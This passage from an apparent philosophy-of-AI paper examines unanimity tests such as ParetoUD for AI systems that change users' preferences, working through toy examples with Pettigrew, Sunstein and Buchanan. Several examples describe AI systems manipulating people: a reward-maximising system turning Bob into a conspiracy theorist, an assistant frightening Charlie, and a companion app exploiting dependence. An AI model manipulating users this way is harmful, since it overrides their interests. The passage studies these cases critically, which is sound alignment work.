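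A fixed list prevents the problem without relying on March's goodwill. If the company has to satisfy all three selves each time, the lessons still pass, but the January self blocks the extension. The same holds for any number of changes. If $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and each later one passes the test against the one before it, then

$$EU_\theta(\pi_0) \le EU_\theta(\pi_1) \le \dots \le EU_\theta(\pi_n)$$

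for every self θ on the list, so none can end up below where it started. This guarantee fails for any self that the company drops from the list along the way. Keeping the original baseline but updating the list would not be enough, because the March and June selves also prefer every evening to nothing.

The drawback is that the January self keeps its veto indefinitely. Gul and Pesendorfer's complaint about guarding the interests of former selves would apply to a 40-year-old whose assistant still had to satisfy the self who installed it at 20. But the veto restrains only the assistant, so the 40-year-old can still find company every evening without it.

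The company would also have to decide when the list begins. Most people would exclude a child's preferences, but Mitrouchev and Buonomo doubt that any general rule could identify when a person's judgement is mature. They note that some people may understand their lives best at 24 and others at 67. If the list restarted with every software update, the person could drift as before.

### News or clickbait as the default

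The baseline raises similar problems. Carroll and colleagues describe it as the system not existing. But in their clickbait example the system can only show ordinary news or clickbait, so they have to treat one of these as inaction. They choose ordinary news because they expect a site that ranks posts by upvotes to show it by default, and they call the choice "somewhat arbitrary".

The normal reader enjoys clickbait more than news, but the disillusioned reader prefers news. Suppose the system shows $H$ items and $p$ is the expected number that are clickbait. Each self's total is then

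$$EU_\theta = H\,R_\theta(\text{news}) + p\,\big[R_\theta(\text{clickbait}) - R_\theta(\text{news})\big]$$

The bracket is positive for the normal reader and negative for the disillusioned one, so raising $p$ helps the first and harms the second. If news is the baseline, $p$ starts at zero and the disillusioned reader blocks any increase, so only news passes. If clickbait is the baseline, $p$ starts at $H$ and the normal reader blocks any decrease, so only clickbait passes.

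The exact rewards don't affect this result, as long as the two readers' preferences are opposed. If the default is four clickbait items in every ten, the system must keep showing an average of four in ten. Requiring efficiency doesn't narrow the choice, because every mixture is efficient. The test therefore preserves whatever the designer has called doing nothing. A company that had shown clickbait for years could treat it as the baseline, and would then fail the test if it showed less.

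Researchers who study how social media algorithms amplify some posts over others have the same difficulty, because they need a neutral feed for comparison. Carroll and colleagues list several that these researchers have used, of which showing the newest posts first may be the most common. Suppose a company proposes a feed that a new user would score at 45 and a habitual user at 60. With the invented scores below, the verdict depends on which comparison the company makes.

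| Baseline | New user | Habitual user | Does the proposed feed pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random posts | 20 | 25 | Yes |
| Newest posts first | 40 | 50 | Yes |
| Another company's feed | 50 | 55 | No, the new user objects |
| No platform | 55 | 10 | No, the new user objects |

A baseline that is worse for every self never makes the test harder to pass, so a company that wants approval has a reason to compare its feed with random posts. The company chooses the baseline here, whereas in the cinema example the baseline depended on which film each user would have seen without the assistant.

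### When people already depend on the system

"The system not existing" is also ambiguous once people have used a system for some time. It could mean that the system never existed or that it stops today. For example, the user of a companion app may have lost touch with friends while using it. These invented scores are from the self who first installed the app and the self who now depends on it.

| Course of events | Earlier self | Dependent self |
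|---|---|---|
| The app never existed | 60 | 50 |
| Wean the user off gradually | 50 | 40 |
| Continue as now | 40 | 45 |
| Charge more and send more notifications | 35 | 30 |
| Withdraw the app today | 30 | 10 |

If the baseline is withdrawal, every other available policy satisfies UD, including the higher charges. ParetoUD rejects the higher charges as long as the current service remains available, because both selves prefer it, but the company could discontinue that service. The more the user depends on the app, the worse withdrawal becomes, and the less the company has to offer to improve on it. This could happen with real companions, since people in Kirk and colleagues' experiment grew sadder about conversations ending over the weeks.

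If the baseline is the current service, the dependent self blocks gradual weaning. If the baseline is that the app never existed, none of the available policies passes the test. In Carroll and colleagues' model, the system can always fall back on inaction, but the company cannot now choose for the app never to have existed, so whatever it does next would fail.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that inaction is difficult to define in practice, and they advise designers to be especially cautious about influencing people where inaction is hardest to define. The advice is sensible before a launch, but it doesn't settle which option a company should choose for users who already depend on its product.

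### Does unanimity favour whatever already exists?

Unanimity rules have a *status quo bias*, because any objector can block a change but nobody has to agree to the existing arrangement. *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), by James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, gives the best-known defence of such rules for citizens. Requiring everyone's agreement prevents anyone from imposing a collective decision on others, whereas majority rule lets the winners impose costs on the losers. People who would gain from a change can offer objectors something in return for their agreement.

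Part of this defence applies to temporal selves. Suppose Derek's assistant could find him a comfortable part-time job. The poet would value it at 12 points a year, but ambitious Derek would lose 4 points a year because it would take time from his other plans. Over ten years, the job alone gives ambitious Derek −40 and the poet 120, so it fails. Poetry alone also fails, but poetry and the job together give ambitious Derek 60 and the poet 20, so the combination passes. A veto can therefore be a reason to look for a better package, though one may not exist.

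Buchanan and Tullock wanted citizens to agree unanimously on the rules for making decisions, which could then include majority voting. They did not want unanimity for every decision, because reaching agreement takes time and lets people hold out for more. They expected agreement on rules to be easier because people choosing a long-lasting rule cannot tell which side they will be on when it is used. Carroll and colleagues' test loses this advantage because it judges policies using the scores of selves whose preferences are already fixed. The poet, for example, already knows which Derek he is when he objects. A person could agree on rules with an assistant before knowing how they would change, but the self who made that agreement would again be deciding for the others.

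Buchanan later answered the charge of status quo bias by arguing that reform has to start from the situation people are in, however they got there. This is reasonable for citizens with existing rights and property, but less convincing when the company that wants approval created the situation, as with a feed that has shown clickbait for ten years. Its readers never agreed to that, but if today's feed is the baseline, the company can't stop showing clickbait without the agreement of the self that enjoys it.

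## When the criteria rule out everything or nothing

Because the two clickbait readers wanted opposite things, the unanimity test allowed only the mixture the designer had chosen as the baseline, while efficiency allowed every mixture. A criterion is *vacuous* if it rules out everything except the baseline or rules out nothing. If we know what a system can do and how each self would score each option, we can work out in advance whether a criterion will be vacuous.

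### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the leading example of Carroll and colleagues, an AI system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. He becomes a conspiracy theorist if it shows them, and has his original views at the next step if it does nothing. Natural Bob never wants to see the theories, even at times when he would believe them, while influenced Bob always wants to see them, even at times when he wouldn't.

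| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the system shows the theories at an average share $p$ of the steps. The selves' scores depend only on what the system does, so their expected scores per step are

$$\text{natural Bob: } 10(1-p) - 100p = 10 - 110p$$

$$\text{influenced Bob: } -100(1-p) + 100p = -100 + 200p$$

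Natural Bob gets 10 per step under inaction and less under any $p$ above zero, so the unanimity test allows only $p = 0$. Efficiency allows every $p$ from 0 to 1, because raising $p$ harms natural Bob and lowering it harms influenced Bob. By that standard, showing Bob conspiracy theories at every step is as acceptable as leaving him alone.

ParetoUD requires both conditions, so it leaves Bob alone, which Carroll and colleagues consider desirable. A system maximizing real-time reward would convert him if it planned at least three steps ahead. Over three steps, showing him the theories every time earns −100 from natural Bob and then 100 twice from influenced Bob, for a total of 100, while doing nothing earns 30.

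The two failures here are connected. A policy that passed the unanimity test and made some self better off would be a Pareto improvement on inaction, so inaction would not be efficient. Therefore, whenever efficiency rules out nothing, the unanimity test allows only inaction and policies that tie with it for every self. The reverse is not true. If the system could also play a loud alarm that both Bobs scored at −200, efficiency would rule out the alarm, but the unanimity test would still allow only inaction.

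### When no policy can help every self

We can state exactly when the selves have nothing to gain together. Let $g_\theta(\pi)$, the gain of self θ from policy π, be the self's expected total under π minus its expected total under inaction. Assume the system can draw a policy by lottery at the start and then follow it. Each self's gain from the lottery is then the probability-weighted average of its gains from the policies.

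Under this assumption, no policy makes every self strictly better off exactly when there are weights $w_\theta$, none negative and not all zero, such that

$$\sum_\theta w_\theta\, g_\theta(\pi) \le 0 \quad \text{for every policy } \pi$$

In other words, inaction is already optimal for someone who adds up the selves' totals using those weights.

One direction of the proof is immediate. If such weights exist, no policy can make every self strictly better off, because the weighted sum of the selves' gains would then be positive, contradicting the inequality.

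The other direction is easiest to see in a diagram with two selves. Each policy is a point, with one self's gain measured to the right and the other's measured upwards. Inaction is at the origin, where both gains are zero. Lotteries fill in the straight line between any two points, so together the policies form a shape without dents or holes. The points that both selves strictly prefer to inaction are those in the upper-right quarter, excluding its edges.

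Suppose the shape never enters that quarter. A straight line can always separate two regions that have no dents and do not overlap. Here the line must pass through the origin, because the origin belongs to the shape and is also the corner of the quarter. The line cannot slope upwards to the right, since it would then cut through the quarter. An arrow at right angles to the line, pointing towards the quarter, therefore never points left or down. The arrow's two components are the weights we need, because the weighted sum of gains is zero on the line and at most zero on the shape's side. With more than two selves, a flat surface replaces the line and the argument is the same.

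For Bob, the shape is the line segment from the origin to (−110, 200). Inaction is optimal if natural Bob's weight is at least 1.82 times influenced Bob's, including when natural Bob has all the weight. In general, if even one reachable self likes inaction best, no policy can make every self strictly better off than inaction does.

Selves can also block one another when none of them likes inaction best. In the earlier coin-toss example, refusing fast food gave earlier Alice a gain of 6 and later Alice a loss of 30, while ordering it without comment gave earlier Alice a loss of 2 and later Alice a gain of 40. No weights make inaction optimal, because earlier Alice's weight would have to be at most five times later Alice's for refusal to be no better than inaction, but at least twenty times later Alice's for ordering to be no better. The condition therefore guarantees that some lottery helps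 both, such as the coin toss. If later Alice gained only 5 from ordering, weights of 3 for earlier Alice and 1 for later Alice would give refusal a score of −12 and ordering a score of −1. Inaction, which scores 0, would then be optimal, and no lottery would help both.

The coin-toss example also shows why the condition needs lotteries. Without them, neither policy passes the unanimity test, even though no weighting favours inaction. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) similarly finds that if a system cannot randomise, some efficient policies may not be optimal under any weighting.

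### Nothing to gain and nothing allowed

A policy can pass the unanimity test without making every self strictly better off. If the conspiracy theories neither helped nor harmed natural Bob, his gain would be 0 and the other self's would be 200. Inaction would still be optimal with all the weight on natural Bob, but showing the theories would pass the test because neither self would lose.

To rule out such cases, we need strictly positive weights, which guaranteed an efficient policy in the linear programme. Qiu and colleagues also prove the converse, that when random policies are available, every Pareto efficient policy is optimal under some strictly positive weights. Allowing zero weights adds policies that are only *weakly* efficient, meaning no alternative is strictly better for every self. ParetoUD therefore selects inaction, or a policy that ties with it for every self, exactly when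 some strictly positive weights make inaction optimal.

Critch and Russell (2017) prove a related result in *Servant of Many Masters* for an AI system acting for two people. The weights in their result can be zero, so some of the policies it covers are only weakly efficient.

Their result does not require the two people to agree about probabilities. In their example, two people are about to receive a cake whose colour they have not seen. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. One is 90% sure the cake is red, and the other is 90% sure it is green. If they agree to give it all to whoever is right, each expects 27, more than the 20 from sharing.

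Temporal selves with different beliefs could make similar bets. Natural Bob and influenced Bob presumably disagree about many things that a system could observe, so letting each self use its own probabilities might lead them to agree when they otherwise wouldn't. But at least one would be agreeing because of a mistaken forecast.

### How agreement shrinks as selves multiply

Suppose each self has a 90% chance of accepting a given policy, independently of the others. The probability that they all accept it is $0.9^7$, or about 0.48, for seven selves and $0.9^{20}$, or about 0.12, for twenty.

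The selves of one person are not independent, so the probability that a policy passes depends on how their objections overlap. If the twenty selves always agreed, the probability would still be 0.9. If no two of them ever objected to the same policy, ten selves would be enough to ensure that one always objected. A designer can also try more than one policy. If ten policies each have an independent 12% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is almost three in four. But similar policies tend to attract similar objections, so ten versions of one idea have much worse odds.

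A theorem that J. G. Wendel proved in 1962 lets us consider a range of changes at once. For example, the designer of an assistant that someone already uses might be able to turn three features up or down: how often it mentions health, how blunt it is and how much it talks about money. For small changes, we can represent each self's opinion as an arrow pointing in the direction that self would most like the assistant to change. Each self likes changes less than 90 degrees from its arrow and dislikes those more than 90 degrees away. Some change pleases every self exactly when all the arrows lie on the same side of some plane through their shared starting point.

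Morrison (2013), in *From bocce to positivity*, introduces the theorem with the question of how often all the balls in a game of bocce land to one side of the target ball. For $n$ selves and $d$ adjustable features, the probability that some change pleases everyone is

$$P(n,d) = \frac{1}{2^{\,n-1}} \sum_{j=0}^{d-1} \binom{n-1}{j}$$

With ten selves and three features, this is (1 + 9 + 36)/512, or about 0.09.

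To prove this, we count patterns of approval. Each self's arrow defines a plane that separates the changes that self likes from those it dislikes. Ten such planes through one point normally divide three-dimensional space into 92 regions, each with its own pattern of likes and dislikes, so only 92 of the 1,024 conceivable patterns occur. If reversing any self's arrow would give an equally likely situation, universal approval is as likely as any other pattern to be among those 92, and the probability that it occurs is 92/1,024.

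The table gives the probabilities for other numbers of selves and features.

| Selves | 1 feature | 3 features | 5 features | 10 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.875 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.03 | 0.5 | 0.97 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.09 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 20 | less than 0.001 | less than 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.5 |

Agreement is certain if there are at least as many features as selves, and 50% likely if there are half as many. With 100 selves, the probability rises from nearly 0 to nearly 1 as the number of features passes 50. A more capable system can therefore make agreement easier, because it has more features to adjust, or harder, because it can produce more selves with a veto.

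These figures depend on strong assumptions. Morrison assumes that the arrows are independent, that each is as likely to point in any direction as in the opposite one, and that they do not line up in special ways. *Absorption Probabilities for Random Convex Hulls* (2026) replaces independence with the weaker condition that reversing any of the arrows leaves their joint distribution unchanged. The figures also assume that the designer can adjust every feature in both directions and that each self's gains are proportional to the size of the change.

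The assumption that opposite directions are equally likely is the least plausible. Nearly every self of one person wants accurate information and dislikes losing money, so their arrows will tend to point in similar directions, and agreement will be more common than the table suggests. The assumption that adjustments can go in both directions instead overstates agreement. When the baseline is doing nothing, as with Bob, the system cannot show fewer than zero conspiracy theories, and losing those options can only make agreement less likely. The table shows how quickly agreement can disappear, but it does not estimate how often a real person's selves would agree.

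### A personal trainer with the same numbers

Carroll and colleagues compare Bob with Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which leaves her energised, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. Tired Diana scores doing nothing at 10 and a nudge at −100. Energised Diana scores doing nothing at −100 and a nudge at 100. She wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired, although she knows she won't want it then.

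This example is mathematically the same as the one about conspiracy theories. Both models have one situation, two selves and two actions, with the same transitions and the same four scores, so the unanimity test rules out every nudge as well as every conspiracy theory.

Yet many people would welcome the nudges but not the conspiracy theories. One could argue that energised Diana better represents what she cares about, and few would say the same of influenced Bob. Carroll and colleagues also see a case against nudging Diana, because it may be paternalistic and she may have good reason to want to be left alone.

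Suppose the system should follow natural Bob in one case and energised Diana in the other. A rule based only on the mathematical model has the same input both times, so it must give the same answer, which will be wrong in one case. Carroll and colleagues conclude that even if every case has a single right answer, the model alone may not be enough to identify it. Of the eight objectives they compare, only privileged reward can treat Bob and Diana differently, and only because the designer can choose a different judge for each.

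The reasoning is valid, so a critic has to reject one of its assumptions, perhaps the assumption that the cases call for different answers. Carroll and colleagues are themselves unsure about this one. When assessing each objective's choices, they rate leaving Diana alone as roughly desirable and nudging her as hard to assess. But we can change the story again without changing the numbers. If the nudge were a reminder to take a medicine, and Diana resented reminders only when she had missed a dose, far fewer people would leave her alone.

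A critic could also say that the model is incomplete, because anything relevant to the decision should appear in the scores or the description of the situation. Carroll and colleagues reply that designers will rarely manage to include everything relevant, and that current methods could easily learn very similar scores for two such cases, especially if different people's scores have no common scale.

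Better scores would not help the unanimity test. Suppose careful measurement showed that tired Diana scores a nudge at 5, barely below the 10 she gives to being left alone. A rule that adds up scores could then treat her differently from Bob, but the unanimity test would not, because it depends only on whether each self gains or loses, and tired Diana still loses. As long as there are only these two actions and the selves rank them in opposite ways, the test gives the same answer whatever the scores are.

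A model of how the influence works could distinguish the cases. Bob may come to want the theories because he has acquired false beliefs, while Diana changes her mind after getting up and moving about. Kanwal and Tran represent beliefs separately from preferences, partly to limit this kind of distortion. But someone still has to decide, separately from the scores, that false beliefs disqualify influenced Bob's opinion and that tiredness disqualifies tired Diana's.

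A designer can make such decisions by hand for a single product, but Carroll and colleagues point out that this becomes impractical for systems with many uses. A social media platform, for example, influences people's hobbies, travel plans and politics whatever it shows them, so it would need a rule that handled all of these acceptably.

### Is an empty result a warning or a defect?

Carroll and colleagues call conservatism the main weakness of ParetoUD. They also suggest that if a system has no unambiguously good actions available, people should consider whether to build it at all. That suggestion is sensible in Bob's case. A system that can only turn people into conspiracy theorists should not exist, and we can identify it with the unanimity test without deciding which Bob is right.

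Carroll and colleagues' other examples give this reading some support. They list the best policy under each objective for five cases, and under ParetoUD it is the baseline in four of them. They rate that result as desirable for Bob, Derek and the clickbait readers, and as roughly desirable for Diana. In the fifth case, the system makes Charlie more anxious about dehydration so that he drinks as much water as he originally wanted, which they find hard to assess. ParetoUD and constrained real-time reward, which also yields the baseline in the first four cases, are the only objectives that never yield a policy they consider undesirable. But they designed these examples to show how objectives fail, so we can learn little from them about how often an empty result would be right in practice.

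Kanwal and Tran consider such results a defect. They expect ParetoUD to recommend inaction often in real scenarios, and they write that robustness alone "collapses alignment into triviality" unless we add some way to evaluate preference change. The reason they give overlooks cases like Taylor's choice of career, but their prediction could still be right, because inaction satisfies ParetoUD whenever some strictly positive weighting makes it optimal, and having many reachable selves allows many weightings.

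For an assistant with many uses, however, a completely empty result is unlikely, because one useful service that no self objects to is enough to avoid it. Suppose Bob's system can also send him traffic reports, which natural Bob scores at 12 and influenced Bob at −90. Both selves prefer the reports to inaction, so inaction no longer satisfies ParetoUD.

Unfortunately, the traffic reports also allow the system to show some conspiracy theories. Natural Bob gains 2 from each step with a traffic report and loses 110 from each step with conspiracy theories. If the system always shows one or the other, he breaks even when it shows the theories at one step in 56, and ParetoUD allows any share up to that. The result therefore depends on what the company submits for testing. The conspiracy feature fails on its own, but a complete app that includes a little of it can pass. So although an empty result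 can be a reason not to build a system, a non-empty one does not justify every feature.

How seriously we should take an empty result also depends on how often acceptable systems produce one. Suppose one proposed system in ten should not be built, and all of these give an empty result. If 20% of the acceptable systems also give one, an empty result raises the probability that a system should not be built from 10% to 36%. If 80% of them do, the probability rises only to 12%. Nobody has measured these rates. Kanwal and Tran's prediction suggests that 80% may be closer to the truth than 20% for systems meant mainly to change people, such as therapy chatbots, because some reachable self is likely to dislike the change.

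Not building a system also has drawbacks that the test ignores. Diana, for example, stays on the couch. Carroll and colleagues observe that people generally manage to help one another in acceptable ways, even though it is often ambiguous what counts as help and people have no settled theory of changing selves. They expect designers to have to choose between adding value only where it is unambiguous, which risks favouring inaction, and making difficult judgements about which influence is acceptable. They agree with Kanwal and Tran that the scores are not enough. The main difference is that they see some value in a test that stops when the scores cannot settle the question.

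A designer who gets an empty result can at least find out which self causes it by leaving out one self at a time and repeating the calculation. For Taylor's updated assistant, that self is the monk, whom nobody planned to create, so his objection is a weak reason to abandon the assistant. In Bob's case, the objection comes from natural Bob, who existed before the system did anything, so it deserves much more weight. But tired Diana also existed before her trainer did anything, so this check doesn't distinguish her from Bob either.

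## Changes that every self approves and that still seem wrong

Diana's trainer fails the unanimity test because tired Diana objects to a change that many people would welcome. The opposite error is also possible, since every self can approve of a change that still seems bad for the person.

### Better off, as judged by themselves

Philosophers came across such cases while asking when a government may *nudge* its citizens. A nudge changes how a choice is presented without removing any option or making it much harder or more expensive to choose. For example, a library café can list healthy dishes at the top of the menu, because people tend to favour whatever they see first. In *Nudge* (2008), Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein wrote that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". Pettigrew interprets this as an imaginary interview after the nudge. We imagine that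 the person has unlimited time, all the relevant evidence and a mind free of bias, and ask whether they are glad they were nudged. Being glad of the choice isn't enough, because some people would rather choose badly by themselves than well with help.

*Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) separates nudges that help people get what they already want, or overcome a lack of self-control, from nudges that produce the preferences by which people later judge the nudge. When a nudge produces the preferences, the test of whether people judge themselves better off may not give a single answer, since they could be content after either of two opposite nudges.

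The problem is most serious for what the philosopher L. A. Paul calls transformative experiences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* defines these as experiences that teach people something they could not have learned otherwise and change their core preferences or goals, as falling in love can. Paul and Sunstein worried that a nudge towards such an experience could create the values that lead people to approve of it. In a case that Pettigrew calls Happy Parent, a government nudges someone who prefers a child-free life into adopting. The new parent loves the child and is glad of the nudge, so the nudge meets the criterion, even though the government led this person away from what they wanted and changed their preferences. In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) conclude that the criterion is indeterminate for life-changing decisions, because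 people might be happy whichever way they choose.

People reason in a similar way in private. Someone comfortable on the sofa may go for a run because they'll be glad they did. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman argued in 2009 that this reasoning can be sensible but is not reliable in general. In an example Pettigrew adapts from Harman, Deborah has a virus, and any child she conceives now will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, her child will face no such risk. If she doesn't wait, she'll be glad she went ahead, because she will come to love the child she has and prefer that child to any other, but that is a bad reason not to wait.

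The runner is later glad because of something they already cared about on the sofa, whereas Deborah is later glad because of an attachment that the decision itself creates. A natural repair is to ask the person before the decision as well as after it. Asked beforehand, Deborah would object to conceiving straight away, and the child-free person would object to the government's nudge. The extra question is also imaginary, so it wouldn't spoil nudges that work only on people who don't notice them.

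### A parent who agrees both times

Pettigrew uses a case he calls Unhappy Parent to show that approval from both the earlier and the later self is not enough to justify a choice. Someone without children highly values both a life as a parent and a child-free life, but slightly prefers parenthood. If they adopt, they will come to value their life as a parent little and the child-free alternative even less.

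| | Value of child-free life | Value of life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Before deciding | 120 | 128 |
| After adopting | 8 | 12 |
| After deciding not to adopt | 120 | 128 |

This person wants to adopt, and will be glad they did if they go ahead. If they don't adopt, they will slightly regret it. Yet as a parent they will value their life at 12, while if they stay child-free they will value it at 120. Pettigrew thinks it would be better to stay child-free and put up with the regret, and that a government shouldn't nudge the person to adopt.

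A unanimity test can't support that verdict. Encouraging adoption raises the earlier self's score by 8 and the parent's by 4, so it is UD. ParetoUD also rules out doing nothing, because adoption is a Pareto improvement on inaction. Every reachable self ranks adoption first, so the case isn't normatively ambiguous, and Carroll and colleagues think it natural in such cases to call the shared favourite optimal. Changing the weights in the linear programme wouldn't change this result, because adoption scores higher for every self.

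### Averaging over the selves in each life

Pettigrew blames the kind of score that the two selves use. A self's *local* utilities record only its own values at the time. He thinks people should decide by their *global* utilities, which average the local utilities of all the selves in a possible life. With one self before the decision and one after it, the present self scores a life as

$$G(\text{life}) = w\,u_{\text{now}}(\text{life}) + (1-w)\,u_{\text{later}}(\text{life})$$

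Here $w$ is the weight the present self gives itself, and $u_{\text{later}}$ is the score given by the later self who would exist in that life. A nudge is legitimate only if the person's global utilities favour it both before and after.

Suppose the present self gives itself a weight of ¾. In Unhappy Parent, life as a parent scores

$$\tfrac34 \times 128 + \tfrac14 \times 12 = 99$$

The child-free life scores 120, because both selves in that life value it at 120. The nudge fails beforehand, and would pass only if the present self gave itself more than about 93% of the weight. It also fails afterwards if the parent in turn takes ¾ of the weight, because parenthood then scores 41.

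In Happy Parent, the person values the child-free life at 12 and parenthood at 8 before deciding, and keeps those values if they don't adopt. After adopting, they value the child-free life at 4 and parenthood at 128. With the same weights, parenthood scores

$$\tfrac34 \times 8 + \tfrac14 \times 128 = 38$$

and the child-free life scores 12. The nudge passes, although the present self's own values oppose it. Pettigrew's remedy and the test of Carroll and colleagues therefore disagree about both cases.

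| | Earlier self's gain from adopting | Parent's gain from adopting | UD | Global utilities beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhappy Parent | +8 | +4 | Passes | Fails, 99 to 120 |
| Happy Parent | −4 | +124 | Fails | Passes, 38 to 12 |

UD extends the before-and-after condition to AI policies, but it compares the judgments each self would make by its own standards, so it generalises the version that Pettigrew rejects. Carroll and colleagues partly acknowledge this in a footnote, where they note that Pettigrew requires approval only according to people's global utilities.

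### Can anyone compare 12 with 120?

The remedy works because a different later self scores each life. If the parent scored both, parenthood would average 99 and the child-free life 92, and the nudge would pass beforehand. To reject it, we have to compare the parent's score of 12 with the 120 that a self who never adopted would give.

That comparison requires the two selves' scores to share a scale, which Pareto criteria avoid. Suppose we add 108 to both of the parent's scores, making them 116 and 120. The parent still prefers parenthood by 4 points, but parenthood's global score rises to 126 beforehand and, with the weights reversed, 122 afterwards. Both are above 120, so the nudge now passes. The parent's original scores may be lower only because the parent scores more harshly than the earlier self. A defender of UD can therefore say that the counterexample assumes a shared scale, which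 the test was designed not to need.

But "I would come to value my life very little" is meaningful, and most people would want to know it before adopting the change. A test that leaves out this information is incomplete, even if nobody can say exactly how much the information should count.

Comparing levels can also justify steering that nobody wants, as in the earlier example where the influenced self scored everything higher. If we fully accept Carroll and colleagues' reply that the selves' shared judgement should prevail, we should also accept the nudge in Unhappy Parent. Rejecting both the steering and the nudge would require a principle on which low scores count against a change but high scores don't count in its favour.

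Carroll and colleagues also doubt that a person's weights can be kept separate from their scores. They ask whether natural Bob's low score for becoming a conspiracy theorist already reflects how much he cares about being a happy one. In Unhappy Parent, the earlier self's 128 is likewise a score for the whole life, including the later disappointment. If that self knows about the disappointment and still gives 128, averaging in the parent's 12 counts the disappointment twice. If it doesn't know, we could tell it and ask again.

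Telling the earlier self might not be enough. If becoming a parent is a transformative experience, the earlier self can know that it will value its life at 12 without knowing what that would be like. The imaginary interview is meant to supply all the relevant evidence, but it's unclear how it could include evidence that people get only by becoming parents. This is a reason to give the parent some say about parenthood, though it doesn't settle how much.

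### Weights that nobody knows or nobody has set

Pettigrew holds that a person should normally give some weight to every self, though not to one whose values they consider morally abhorrent. If a decision affects some future selves much more than others, the person may owe those selves more weight. Beyond these requirements, people may favour selves they recognise themselves in. Someone who doesn't recognise themselves in the parent they would become can give that self a low weight, but they don't have to.

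Different people can therefore reach different verdicts from the same scores, so an outsider judging a particular case has to find out that person's weights. Pettigrew suggests looking at what the person has said and chosen before, and at what other people say and choose. If people generally give less weight to selves they don't identify with, then someone who says "I don't recognise the person I'd become" is probably giving the parent very little weight. In Happy Parent, the nudge would fail beforehand if the present self had more than about 97% of the weight. But an assistant could change this evidence by spending some weeks helping the person imagine family life. The parent might then seem less alien, and the weights could shift before anyone asked about them.

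The later self's score can also change. With a weight of ¼, the nudge in Happy Parent passes if the parent values parenthood above 24. An assistant that could make people enthusiastic about whatever it had chosen for them would often meet that threshold. Under UD, their enthusiasm wouldn't help, because the earlier self's loss of 4 would still block the policy. So Pettigrew's remedy avoids one bad result, but it sometimes lets a policy pass because the policy changed the later self's values, which a veto for the earlier self would prevent.

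Often there are no weights to discover. Many people have never decided how much their retired selves should count when they choose a pension contribution. Suppose the person in Happy Parent hasn't set any weights, but would set ones that favour staying child-free if they thought about it. Pettigrew thinks it would be wrong for the government to nudge them into adopting, because a government that may shape its citizens' aims has too much power, as it would if it put party propaganda into schools. He adds that this objection may apply to any actor with great power over someone's life, which could include a company whose assistant advises people every day. He doesn't think the nudge is wrong for reasons of autonomy. On one common view, people are autonomous if they endorse their aims after reflecting on them and on how they came to have them, and the new parent may well do so.

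Pettigrew thinks that nudging someone into a life-changing experience can be legitimate if they would have set weights that favour the nudge, but that it is hard to know whether they would have. The evidence would nearly always be statistical. A government might find that almost everyone in similar circumstances who had thought about it gave their future selves a lot of weight. Some people would resent a prediction based on others like them, but Pettigrew doesn't think it denies their freedom. We can predict that someone will choose an hour of pleasure over an hour of pain without supposing that they couldn't choose the pain.

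Carroll and colleagues consider his framework a significant advance but see a further problem with decisions that take many steps. If people reset their weights at each step, even reasonable weights could produce inconsistent plans. For example, an assistant might encourage someone through the first half of an adoption process and discourage them during the second.

### Frightening Charlie into drinking water

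The nudge leads people to become parents, and parenthood then changes them. In the dehydration example of Carroll and colleagues, the AI system changes the person directly. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. The system can do nothing, or it can make him anxious enough about dehydration that he aims for three or four units. If he aims for three, he will drink the two he originally wanted.

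His scores combine disappointment at missing his target with worry about it. Original Charlie scores one unit a day at −1 and two units at 0. The more anxious Charlie, who aims for three, scores two units at −5. If 1 point of this is disappointment and the other 4 are worry, which he would feel however much he drank, then he scores one unit a day at −6.

| | One unit a day | Two units a day |
|---|---|---|
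| Original Charlie, who aims for two | −1 | 0 |
| More anxious Charlie, who aims for three | −6 | −5 |

Both prefer two units to one. A still more anxious Charlie, who aims for four, would presumably agree, since two is closer to his target. So the option of frightening Charlie passes the unanimity test, and ParetoUD selects it. But Charlie lives at −5 if the system frightens him, compared with −1 if it does nothing.

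The worry doesn't affect the result because it lowers the anxious Charlie's scores for inaction and for the policy by the same 4 points, and the test depends only on the difference between them. Even if the worry lowered both scores by 400 points, he would still prefer two units to one.

These scores wouldn't even favour a gentler method. If the system could get Charlie to drink two units with a reminder that caused no anxiety, each Charlie would score the reminder the same as the scare, because both lead to two units. ParetoUD would then permit either. A designer could add a penalty for frightening people, but would first have to decide that fear is an unacceptable means, a judgement that comes from outside the comparison.

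Real-time reward and final reward both favour turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, but they favour leaving Charlie alone. They count the scores of selves who actually exist, so Charlie's worry counts as a loss. Under Pettigrew's averaging, the scare narrowly fails. With a weight of ¾ on original Charlie, it scores −1.25, against −1 for doing nothing. It would pass beforehand if original Charlie had more than 80% of the weight.

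Carroll and colleagues call this example somewhat implausible, and their hesitation about ParetoUD's choice is understandable. Anti-smoking campaigns frighten people for their own good, and many ex-smokers are grateful, but those campaigns prevent a serious harm. Charlie avoids only a mild disappointment and ends up with a larger, lasting worry.

### Preferences that adapted before the assistant arrived

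In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster examined *adaptive preferences*, which people form unintentionally in response to what they can get. He took the title from the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster asked why we should judge a policy by how well it satisfies people's wants if they have already limited those wants to what is possible for them.

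A unanimity test gives some protection when the assistant itself causes the adaptation, because the earlier self still has the original desire and can object. It gives much less if the person adapted years ago. Suppose someone moves to a new city, fails to make friends and decides that they never much liked company. An assistant offers to talk to them every evening. They prefer this to another silent evening, and still do after a year, so the offer passes the test. Encouraging them to join a choir fails the test, because their present self would rather stay at home than sing with strangers.

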